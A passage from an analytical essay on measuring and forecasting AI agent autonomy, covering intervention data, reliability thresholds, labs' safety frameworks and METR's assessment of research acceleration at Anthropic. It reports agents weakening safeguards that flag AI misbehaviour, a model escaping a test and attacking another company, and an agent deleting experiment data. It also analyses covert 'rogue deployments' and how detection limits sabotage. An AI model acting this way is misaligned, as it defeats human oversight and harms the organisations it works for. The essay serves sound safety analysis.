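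People may also learn to give better instructions, which raises the success rate even if the model and the mix of tasks stay the same. The reason for the rise makes little difference to a manager estimating how much supervision the team's work will need next month, but it matters a great deal for a forecast, because people can run out of better ways to choose and describe tasks while models keep improving, or models can stop improving while people keep finding better ways.

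All these rates cover only tasks that people chose to give agents. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, so a success rate on delegated tasks is weak evidence of whether an agent could plan a research program. If researchers hold back tasks they expect agents to fail, agents would do worse on a random sample of a researcher's work than on the tasks they currently get.

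### When an intervention is not a failure

In OpenAI's November figures, an intervention ends unaided work, which is a reasonable way to measure autonomy but a strict test of ability. If more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, as they had earlier in the year, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that agents and people together completed more than 70% of these tasks. The share of successes involving an intervention has probably fallen since earlier in the year, and the change of method makes the calculation rough, but the gap between the unaided and combined success rates could be wide.

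People sometimes intervene for reasons other than an agent's mistakes. For example, a researcher may see an early result and ask for an extra experiment. An agent may also be right to stop and ask. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Most companies would want an agent to ask before deploying. An agent that deployed the fix without asking would look more autonomous in the data and might be more dangerous.

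A run without interventions may still have gone wrong, since people can only respond to problems they notice. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. An agent can do this and still complete its assigned task without anyone stepping in.

### Where in a run do people step in?

No company appears to publish when in a run people intervene. OpenAI's September report shows how often people intervened in tasks of each length, but not whether they did so in the first few minutes or near the end. A step-level curve from real work would need that information, because two agents could both need help on half of their tasks but at different points. One might misunderstand the request at the start and then work without trouble, while the other might lose track of the job after several hours.

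A company could build such a curve from its session records by noting the step at which someone first intervened in each run, and why. If the intervention had nothing to do with a mistake, the run should count as unaided up to that step and then drop out of the calculation. Survival analysis calls this censoring. Medical researchers do the same with a patient who moves abroad two years into a trial, counting the patient as having survived for those two years.

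Suppose 100 runs are still going at step 50, and researchers interrupt 20 of them over the next 50 steps, 5 because the agent had gone off course and 15 because the researcher wanted something extra. Counting every interruption as a failure gives a 20% chance of failing between steps 50 and 100. If only the 5 count as failures, and the other 15 runs are included only until they are interrupted, the estimate is about 5%.

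This correction works only if the interruptions are unrelated to how well the run is going. They often won't be, because people pay more attention to runs that look likely to fail. If researchers add a clarification just before an agent would have gone wrong, the run counts as a harmless interruption instead of a failure, and the curve overstates the agent's reliability.

An intervention can also come long after the mistake that prompted it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the fault usually came early and its symptoms much later. A researcher who intervenes at step 80 may be responding to an error at step 15, so someone would have to trace each problem to its source before using the data to measure how the hazard changes during a run. The company would also need to check a sample of uninterrupted runs for mistakes that nobody noticed.

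## Which levels of autonomy matter for risk, and how reliable must an agent be?

People who say that an agent "can run autonomously" may mean that it is sensible to leave it unattended, or that it could do serious harm if nobody were watching. These claims require very different success rates. An agent that fails nine times in ten is too unreliable to run a company's payroll, but it might still be useful to a thief who can try as often as they like.

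### When leaving an agent alone pays

Suppose a successful run is worth v, a failed run costs c, and the agent succeeds with probability p. The average gain from a run is

pv − (1 − p)c

which is above zero when

p > c / (c + v)

Each success rate therefore suits jobs with a particular ratio of cost to value.

| Cost of a failure, compared with the value of a success | Success rate needed to break even |
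|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 99 times | 99% |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to give an agent without review. By this rule, 80% is the right threshold when a failure does about four times as much harm as a success does good, so it is too strict for a throwaway script and too lax for sending payments.

The cost c is an average over all failures, so a rare disaster can dominate it. Suppose 99 failures in 100 each cost as much as a success is worth, and the other costs 10,000 times as much. The average cost is then about 101 times the value of a success, and the required success rate is 99%, compared with 50% without the disaster. Damage can also happen in runs that count as successes, as when an agent deleted the only copy of an experiment and still passed its benchmark. Anyone applying the rule should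 count such runs as failures.

The rule compares running the agent unattended with not doing the job at all. Usually there is a third option, which is to have someone check the result. If checking costs m and catches every failure before it does harm, leaving the agent alone is better than checking only when (1 − p)c is less than m, or

p > 1 − m/c

Suppose a success is worth $100, a failure costs $1,000, and a $10 check catches every failure. Running the agent unchecked is better than doing nothing if it succeeds more than 91% of the time, but better than checking only above 99%. At 95%, an unchecked run earns $45 on average and a checked one earns $85. Checking a long piece of work may cost far more than $10, which would lower the 99% threshold towards 91%.

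A manager who needs 99% reliability can learn little from an agent's 50% horizon, because an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours could have a 99% horizon of 30 seconds or 9 minutes, depending on the assumed reliability curve.

### When one success is enough

Someone who needs only one success, and loses nothing by failing, can make up for low reliability with repetition. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

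1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 10% success rate per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. At a 1% success rate, it has a 50% chance in 69 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If each attempt costs a and success is worth v, trying is worthwhile whenever the success rate is above a/v. For example, if success is worth 1,000 times the cost of an attempt, any success rate above 0.1% is enough.

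Searching for security flaws in widely used software comes close to these conditions. The attacker can work on a private copy, running the program shows whether an attack succeeded, and nobody else sees the failures. For this kind of work, the 50% horizon understates what an agent can do. The agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has a 10% horizon of 33 hours under a constant hazard, 74 hours under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and 90 hours under the logistic curve with a slope of 1. These figures are extrapolations, because few test tasks are that long, but all three are several times the 50% horizon.

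Repetition helps much less when the agent always fails on some targets. If an average success rate of 10% means that the agent always succeeds on one target in ten and never on the other nine, 20 attempts on a single target still have only a 10% chance of success. If half the targets are impossible and the agent has a 20% chance on each of the others, 20 attempts on a single target have a 49% chance. In both cases, an attacker who tries 20 different targets still has an 88% chance of at least one success, provided the targets' weaknesses are unrelated. Someone who wants the records of one particular hospital may therefore fail however often they try, while an extortionist who would settle for any hospital can try another.

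Repetition also helps less if somebody notices the failures. Suppose each failure has a chance d of being noticed, and the attempts then stop. With no other limit on attempts, the chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 10% and defenders notice one failure in ten, the chance of success is 53%. If they notice half, it drops to 18%. If they notice every failure, the agent gets one attempt and the chance is 10%.

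The risk of failure compounds with each step for an agent that has to stay hidden, just as it does for an agent repairing a bug. If each step of a secret plan carries a 1% chance of discovery, only 37% of 100-step plans stay secret. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR judged it plausible that the agents AI companies use internally could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge, and that they had a reason to try. Starting one takes a single success, but it then has to go unnoticed for as long as it runs. Monitoring makes that harder only if the agents can't weaken it and somebody acts on what it finds.

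### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy that defines capability levels at which the company plans to take more precautions. None of their autonomy thresholds gives a task length in hours or a required success rate.

All three companies have a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets it at models that could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets it at a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and one way to reach Critical in AI self-improvement is to build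 "a superhuman research-scientist agent". According to the post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI doesn't explain how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The post also says that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the safety document for GPT-5.5.

The cost limits imply a minimum success rate. Suppose an agent's attempt at a task costs a tenth of what a person's work on it would. Anthropic's factor of five then allows 50 attempts per success, so a success rate of 2% would be enough if recognising the success cost nothing. But in a company that had replaced all its researchers, the agents would have to judge one another's work, and Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

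Other thresholds measure how fast AI progresses when AI helps with the research.

- Google's is a model that the company has used to speed up AI development, with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
- Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress.
- OpenAI's, a second way to reach Critical, is a full generation of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

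The same speed-up could therefore cross one company's threshold and fall far short of another's. Doubling the rate of progress might count as substantial at Google, but would be borderline at Anthropic and well below OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's lower High level describes a model with the same impact as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

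Some thresholds concern what an agent could do without human direction. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of every severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped a test and attacked another company, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that if the incident did not cross the threshold, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI first concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

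The Cyber Critical threshold specifies how many kinds of system an agent can break into, but not how often an attempt works. The only threshold that mentions length is OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy, the ability to carry out "a long-horizon sequence of actions", such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI doesn't define "long", and it puts this threshold among its research categories, where the study of the risk is less mature.

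Anthropic and Google also have thresholds for agents that might work against the company. Anthropic's applies to heavily used systems with extensive access and a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Google's applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. This wording sets a low bar, since an agent can meet either threshold without being likely to succeed.

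The companies also attach different consequences to crossing a threshold. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its research levels or uses it for high-risk work inside the company. Anthropic does not have to pause when a model crosses its automated-research threshold, but it commits to an outside review whenever it publishes a heavily redacted risk report on such a model. OpenAI's rules may soon change. OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August.

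### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's acceleration threshold has two main conditions. First, the company must observe or predict that AI capabilities will improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that more acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

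"Double the rate" means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. In the policy's example, those two figures correspond to 17-fold and 729-fold gains per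 year. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous and did not try the unreleased models.

The benchmark estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold, but it depends on how METR analysed the data. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's public graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. A one-time jump makes capabilities arrive sooner but does not mean that progress will stay twice as fast.

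The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest sustained progress, while METR thinks the company may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If so, the policy's ratio is lower than METR's. But Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in 2025, so progress without it would have been slower, which makes the ratio higher.

The second condition is easier to meet. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But this guess makes the first condition harder to meet if the policy compares current progress with the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. Current progress is only 1.67 times as fast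 as that, and would have to reach 2.4 times the old rate to cross the threshold.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

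By November Anthropic's position had changed. Its filing for a stock market listing said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The published evidence supports the weaker conclusion that Anthropic is close to it and could be on either side.

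The unpublished evidence might support a stronger conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. Even the full evidence might leave the question open, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

There is some reason to trust METR's independence. In May it had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was very low. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

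That possibility makes the threshold a poor measure of autonomy. METR found that, on its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Progress can still double while people choose the work and check the results. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. If an agent saves eight hours when it succeeds and wastes one hour of the researcher's time when it fails, using it saves time on average at any success rate above 11%.

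The effect on individual researchers is probably much larger than the effect on progress, because experiments also need computing power. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If labor and computing power matter equally for finding those improvements, researchers' labor would have to be worth four to nine times as much. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treats as very loose evidence.

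### Which horizon fits each threshold?

The companies did not write their thresholds in terms of horizons, so matching them up takes some judgment.

| Threshold | Closest horizon | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Faster progress (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) | 10% to 50% | Researchers can discard failed work cheaply |
| A good assistant for every researcher (OpenAI, High) | 80% | A highly capable engineer would not fail half of their tasks |
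| Fully automated research (all three) | 80% | Nobody outside the system catches its mistakes |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws (OpenAI, Critical) | 10% | Failed attempts are cheap and private |
| Sabotage or loss of control (Anthropic, Google) | 10% or lower | Even a small chance of irreversible harm matters |

The assistant threshold depends on impact, so several agents together could reach it even if no single one is reliable enough. The 80% horizons calculated from OpenAI's October figures were only 10 to 16 minutes, far shorter than you would expect of a good engineer. But a researcher running several agents at once might get as much from them as from one reliable assistant.

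Requiring 99% reliability would be too strict for fully automated research, because people's research projects often fail and agents only need to do about as well as people to replace them. An 80% horizon is a compromise between matching people's success rate and limiting the extra harm done when later work builds on a wrong result. The tasks would have to be whole projects lasting weeks or months, including the choice of what to study. METR's automatically scored tasks do not cover such projects.

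Unlike a failed search for software flaws, a failed sabotage attempt may alert the company. Detection limits the number of attempts, but an agent with a 10% success rate that gets caught whenever it fails would still cause irreversible harm on its first attempt one time in ten. A 1% horizon might be a better warning, but it would depend even more on the shape of the curve than the 10% horizon does.

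None of these thresholds requires the 99% horizon. It matters when deciding whether to let agents do high-stakes work unsupervised, including safety work such as reviewing other agents' actions in place of people.

A company that tracks only the 50% horizon could therefore learn of a danger late. If its agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, that horizon must double twice to reach a cyberattack that would take a skilled person 40 hours. But the agent would already complete between 6% and 20% of tasks of that length, according to the three curves compared earlier.

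## Do step-level curves forecast better than time-horizon trends?

A forecaster can predict when an agent's 50% horizon will rise from 10 hours to 40 by extending the horizon trend, or by measuring how fast the error rate per step is falling and calculating the date from that. In the simplest case the two methods have to agree, because they measure the same thing in different units.

### When both methods give the same date

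Suppose each tool call does work that would take a person w minutes, and each call has the same chance, e, of ruining the task. The depth at 50% success is about 0.69/e calls, so the 50% horizon is

H = 0.69w / e

If w is 3 minutes, a 10-hour horizon corresponds to 200 calls and implies a per-call error rate of about 0.35%. A 40-hour horizon corresponds to 800 calls and implies about 0.087%. To get from 10 to 40 hours, the horizon has to double twice, so the error rate has to halve twice. If each halving takes 131 days, both methods put the 40-hour horizon 262 days away.

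The two methods can forecast the same dates even if the hazard isn't constant. If the curve keeps the same shape from one model to the next, halving the hazard always multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a forecaster who knows the shape can convert either trend into the other.

Step records can change the forecast when agents get better at recovery. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of calls, and one mistake in ten can't be undone. If its successors make mistakes at the same rate but repair 50%, then 75%, then 87.5% of them, the depth at 50% success rises from 139 calls to 277 to 555. Someone who saw only these depths would expect about 1,110 next. But agents can repair at most 90% of their mistakes, so the depth can't pass 693 calls until they make fewer. Forecasters could see that limit in advance if they had a record of which mistakes the agents repaired and which they could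 have repaired.

The shape of the step-level curve can also change. If developers train models on longer tasks, errors late in a run might become rarer while early errors stay as common. Long-task success would then improve faster than short-task results suggest, and a step record would show that the improvement came from fewer late errors.

Finally, step records remain informative when the available tasks are too easy to show an agent's limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Even when an agent passes nearly every task, forecasters can still count the mistakes it makes along the way.

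### Converting steps into hours

The formula for H treats w as a constant, but w differs between kinds of work. The pilot by Khanal and colleagues implies that each tool call replaced 1.8 to 4 minutes of human work on software tasks and 5.6 to 15 minutes on document tasks. If an agent had the same error rate on both and a depth of 200 calls, its 50% horizon would therefore be 6 to 13 hours on software and 19 to 50 hours on documents.

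Agents also differ in how much they do per step. In the computer-use benchmark CLASHarness, runs averaged 26 steps for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5. If both completed 80% of the same tasks, Claude Opus 5's error rate per step would be 2.0%, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 0.9%, even though the two agents would be equally reliable over whole tasks.

This matters most when w changes over time. If a new model writes one program where its predecessor made several separate calls, its horizon can grow while its error rate per call stays the same. At one doubling every 131 days, horizons double about 2.8 times a year. If one of those doublings each year comes from agents doing more per call, the error rate per call halves only 1.8 times a year. A forecaster who extrapolated the error-rate trend and kept w fixed would expect a sixteenfold rise in the horizon to take 2.2 years, when it would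 take 1.4.

Other units have the same problem. Wang and colleagues list seven ways to measure the length of a run, including tokens, clock time and the number of changes the agent makes to the outside world. Runs in Vending-Bench, a simulated business, exceed 20 million tokens, but the individual decisions are simple. A forecaster could instead count subtasks and define each by what it achieves, so the count would stay the same if agents became more efficient. That would make w more stable, but somebody would have to divide every task into subtasks by hand.

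### Why might error rates fall exponentially?

If step-level failures explain the horizon trend, something must make them become less frequent at a steady rate. One simple explanation treats each task as a random draw of subtasks from a large pool. The agent can do most of these subtasks but lacks the knowledge or skill for a fraction e of them. Longer tasks include more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't do. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, even if the agent never gets tired, distracted or confused.

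On this account, the horizon grows exponentially because e shrinks exponentially as developers train models on more examples of each kind of work. If the amount of relevant training data also grows exponentially, the horizon is proportional to some power of the data. That would improve on a trend based only on the date, because it predicts when growth should depart from exponential.

Suppose developers now increase the relevant data tenfold each year and horizons double every 131 days. If data growth slowed to fourfold a year, the same power law would give a doubling time of about 217 days. At 1.5-fold a year, the doubling time would be about two years.

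The account fits the finding that repeated runs of a task usually end the same way, but it doesn't explain why models do better when they spend longer reasoning. Nobody has measured the pool or the fraction e directly, and the amount of "relevant data" is hard to define now that developers rely so heavily on reinforcement learning. For now, the account doesn't provide a better forecast date, but it is a reason to track training inputs as well as the trend.

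### Predicting one model's success on longer tasks

Researchers have directly tested step-level forecasts of how one model will perform on tasks with more steps. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a standard method that divides a task into stages with clear conditions for passing, starts the agent on each stage from a correct state, and multiplies the success rates. If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the method predicts that it will complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, its success rate is about a quarter of the prediction.

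Several experiments covered earlier allow a similar comparison. Most of the forecasts in the table are new calculations that assume a constant hazard or independent stages.

| Test | Forecast from shorter pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden chains, from 4 steps to 8 (Mittal) | 61% | 33% |
| Hidden chains, from 8 steps to 16 (Mittal) | 21% | 12% |
| Arithmetic chains, from 24 steps to 48 (Zhao) | 76% | 22% at most |
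| Twenty linked software operations (APIFlow-Bench) | 35% | 73% |
| A million Tower of Hanoi moves, with voting (MAKER) | 95% or more | one success in one run |

The two rows for hidden chains are averages over the eight models that solved the 4-step version at least once. With about fifteen runs per entry, a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as 82%. This uncertainty explains some of the misses, but not GPT-4o-mini's fall from 100% at 4 steps to 20% at 8.

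Programming tasks show the same pattern as the chains. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in one codebase. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. In another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored around 80% or higher when they attempted milestones separately, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Peng and colleagues caution that nobody has multiplied the separate scores along each project's chain, so some of this drop may be ordinary compounding.

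Step-level forecasts are too high when an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder, and too low when success on one stage makes success on the next more likely. The million-move forecast was probably accurate because no call included history from earlier calls, so a long run was very close to a series of short ones.

Whole-task scores may be better suited to forecasting success on longer tasks. In one experiment, Zhao estimated the Weibull shape, k, as 7.45 from complete tasks of several lengths and 4.20 from checkpoints inside 48-step runs. The difference probably reflects the extra difficulty that a longer task adds to its early steps, although the estimator tended to overestimate k in simulations. A forecast needs to include this extra difficulty, even though researchers have to remove it to study how errors develop within a run.

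However, nobody seems to have tested the horizon method this way. METR's cross-validation left out families of similar tasks, as did Fithian and Nguyen's. A harder test would fit the curve to tasks under an hour and check its predictions on tasks over eight hours. No published study appears to have run both methods on the same tasks.

### Predicting the next model

Forecasters can check old time-horizon trends against later models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, gives three doubling times: 207 days for 2019 to 2025, 172 days for 2023 to 2025 with the shortest tasks excluded, and about three months for models from 2024 alone. The table extends Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon from February 2025 at each rate.

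| Model | 207 days | 172 days | 3 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (6 months later) | 1.8 hours | 2.1 hours | 4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (9 months later) | 2.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (12 months later) | 3.4 hours | 4.4 hours | 16 hours | about 12 hours |

The three-month rate did best. All its forecasts fall within METR's intervals, while every forecast using the 207-day rate falls below them. Kwa and colleagues had good reason to distrust the faster rate because it rested on a single year of models, and they collected results from older models to make the trend more robust. Including those results made these forecasts worse because progress had sped up. It is easy to choose the best rate afterwards, so this check doesn't show that a forecaster in early 2025 would have chosen it.

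Most people also predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that most forecasters on one panel expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked on track in October, but many of Todd's earlier forecasts were too low because they assumed a rate between the old trend and the faster one. Cotra's January forecast for the 50% horizon was too low for much the same reason.

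Recent results are also a better guide for ordinary benchmarks. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) describes a test in which forecasters predicted the next period's scores from earlier scores alone. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, repeating the latest score gave an average error 45.1% lower than using the average of all past scores. With monthly data, methods that modelled the trend did even better.

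Time-horizon trends are ahead for forecasting mainly because step-level curves have no comparable record. To build one, a forecaster would need to run the same per-step test on several generations of models, with the same scaffold and definition of a step. Sinha and colleagues compared frontier models from 2025 at roughly one moment, and later studies used different tasks. No published backtest appears to use falling error rates to predict a later model's horizon.

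### Predicting when agents will cross a threshold

To predict when agents will reach an autonomy threshold, a forecaster has to know how fast they are improving and what level of ability the threshold requires. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, shows how much the required level matters. It estimated that a horizon of about six months of work, which the fast trend would reach in early 2028, would let AI companies roughly double the speed of their research. But METR estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast in October 2026, with AI responsible for most of the increase.

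The reconstruction that Naam cites implies a 50% horizon of about 130 hours in September, while six months of work is about 1,000 hours. If both figures are right, research sped up when the horizon was about an eighth of the length predicted in the post. The difference is nearly three doublings, or ten months at the post's doubling rate. A step-level forecast would have had the same error, because it also requires an assumption about how long a task agents must be able to complete before research speeds up.

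This difficulty is part of why the AI Futures Project moved away from horizons. Its timelines forecast for *AI 2027* extended METR's trend, allowed for doublings to get faster, and added an effect from AI speeding up research. The group has since changed its forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

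In August, the AI Futures Project described two "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to forecast. The first is that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would let a company replace its programmers, and the second is that people disagree about how much the trend will accelerate. If the required 80% horizon could be either one year or three, that uncertainty alone shifts the forecast date by about seven months, assuming horizons double every 131 days. The group gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

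The simplest version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. Changing only the doubling time to 3.5 months moves the date to November 2027. Changing only the starting uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, moves it to April 2030. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the forecaster wants to know, but the estimates depend partly on surveys in which Anthropic's own staff judge how much faster they work.

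Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for all three forecasts, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

METR's November assessment then changed the forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The milestone in the table, a "Superhuman AI Researcher", is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

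| What they extrapolated | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported speed-up of researchers' work | Mid-2028 |

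All the contributors now expect this milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. None of the simple extrapolations uses a time horizon or an error rate per step, but they rely heavily on METR's estimate, which was very uncertain. If progress is 1.3 times its old rate rather than double, and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

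Other forecasts put more probability on later dates. In August, Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The model's figures were 70% and nearly 90%, but Halstead went lower to allow for problems the model might have missed. *METR Time Horizons* gave a median estimate of about three years until artificial general intelligence, or early 2029. Both forecasts came before METR's assessment.

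In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed but is less convinced that progress will then keep accelerating. More research labour has sped up progress so far, which is evidence against the strongest claims that computing power is the bottleneck, but a shortage of computing power could still start to limit progress later.

Neither method has been tested directly on threshold dates. The closest evidence comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. The group later raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. That is a respectable record for a scenario, but it combines predictions about revenue, computing power and benchmarks, so it offers little evidence about horizons alone.

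### How much testing each method needs

If an agent completes n independent steps without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below e once (1 − e)ⁿ falls to 5%. For e = 0.1%, that takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000 steps

Showing that an agent's error rate is below 0.01%, the rate needed to complete the 100-call repair 99% of the time, takes about 30,000 steps without a mistake. An agent also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.05%, it would get through the 3,000 steps needed for a 0.1% limit without a mistake only 22% of the time.

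A program can generate 3,000 arithmetic steps with almost no human work. By comparison, METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 tasks in a single range of lengths. If each task took 40 hours, four human attempts at each would take 48,000 hours, or about 24 years of full-time work.

Steps in the same run are rarely independent, though. If the 3,000 steps come from 30 runs of 100, and the correlation between errors in a run is 0.05, they carry about as much information as 500 independent steps. A perfect record then shows only that the error rate per step is at most 0.6%. In the extreme case, where each run either goes entirely right or goes wrong, 30 perfect runs show only that fewer than about 10% of runs go wrong.

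Test steps may also be easier than real ones. If an agent's error rate is 0.1% on test steps but five times higher at work, it has a 50% chance of completing 139 steps in a row, not 693. Adding more test steps would not correct this. A 40-hour task with a real codebase and an unclear request includes some of the difficulty that the forecaster wants to measure, so a few dozen such tasks can be more useful than a very large number of test steps.

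### A fair test

A useful comparison would give both methods the same evidence. Researchers would build software jobs in several lengths, say 25, 100 and 400 steps, with the longer versions starting with the same work as the shorter ones. They would time people on each version and record whether each agent run was still correct at fixed checkpoints. Zhao's data suggest that this wouldn't require many tasks. Each random split of the data used 50 arithmetic chains of one length and a different 50 of another. Checkpoint records showed that longer tasks made the early steps harder in all 200 splits of one experiment and in 76% of the splits of another.

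The researchers would then choose a cut-off date and fit both methods only to models released before it. The step-level forecaster would estimate the error rate, the share of errors repaired, how both change with depth, and how they have changed from model to model. The horizon forecaster would fit METR's curve with one slope for all models, extend it using a recent doubling time, and include the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals around horizons by 14%. The comparison should also include two simple baselines, one assuming that the next model will do exactly as well as the latest one and the other assuming that the hazard is constant.

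Before anyone ran the later models, each forecaster would commit to each model's probability of success at each task length and its time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% success. The scaffold and the budget per run would have to stay fixed.

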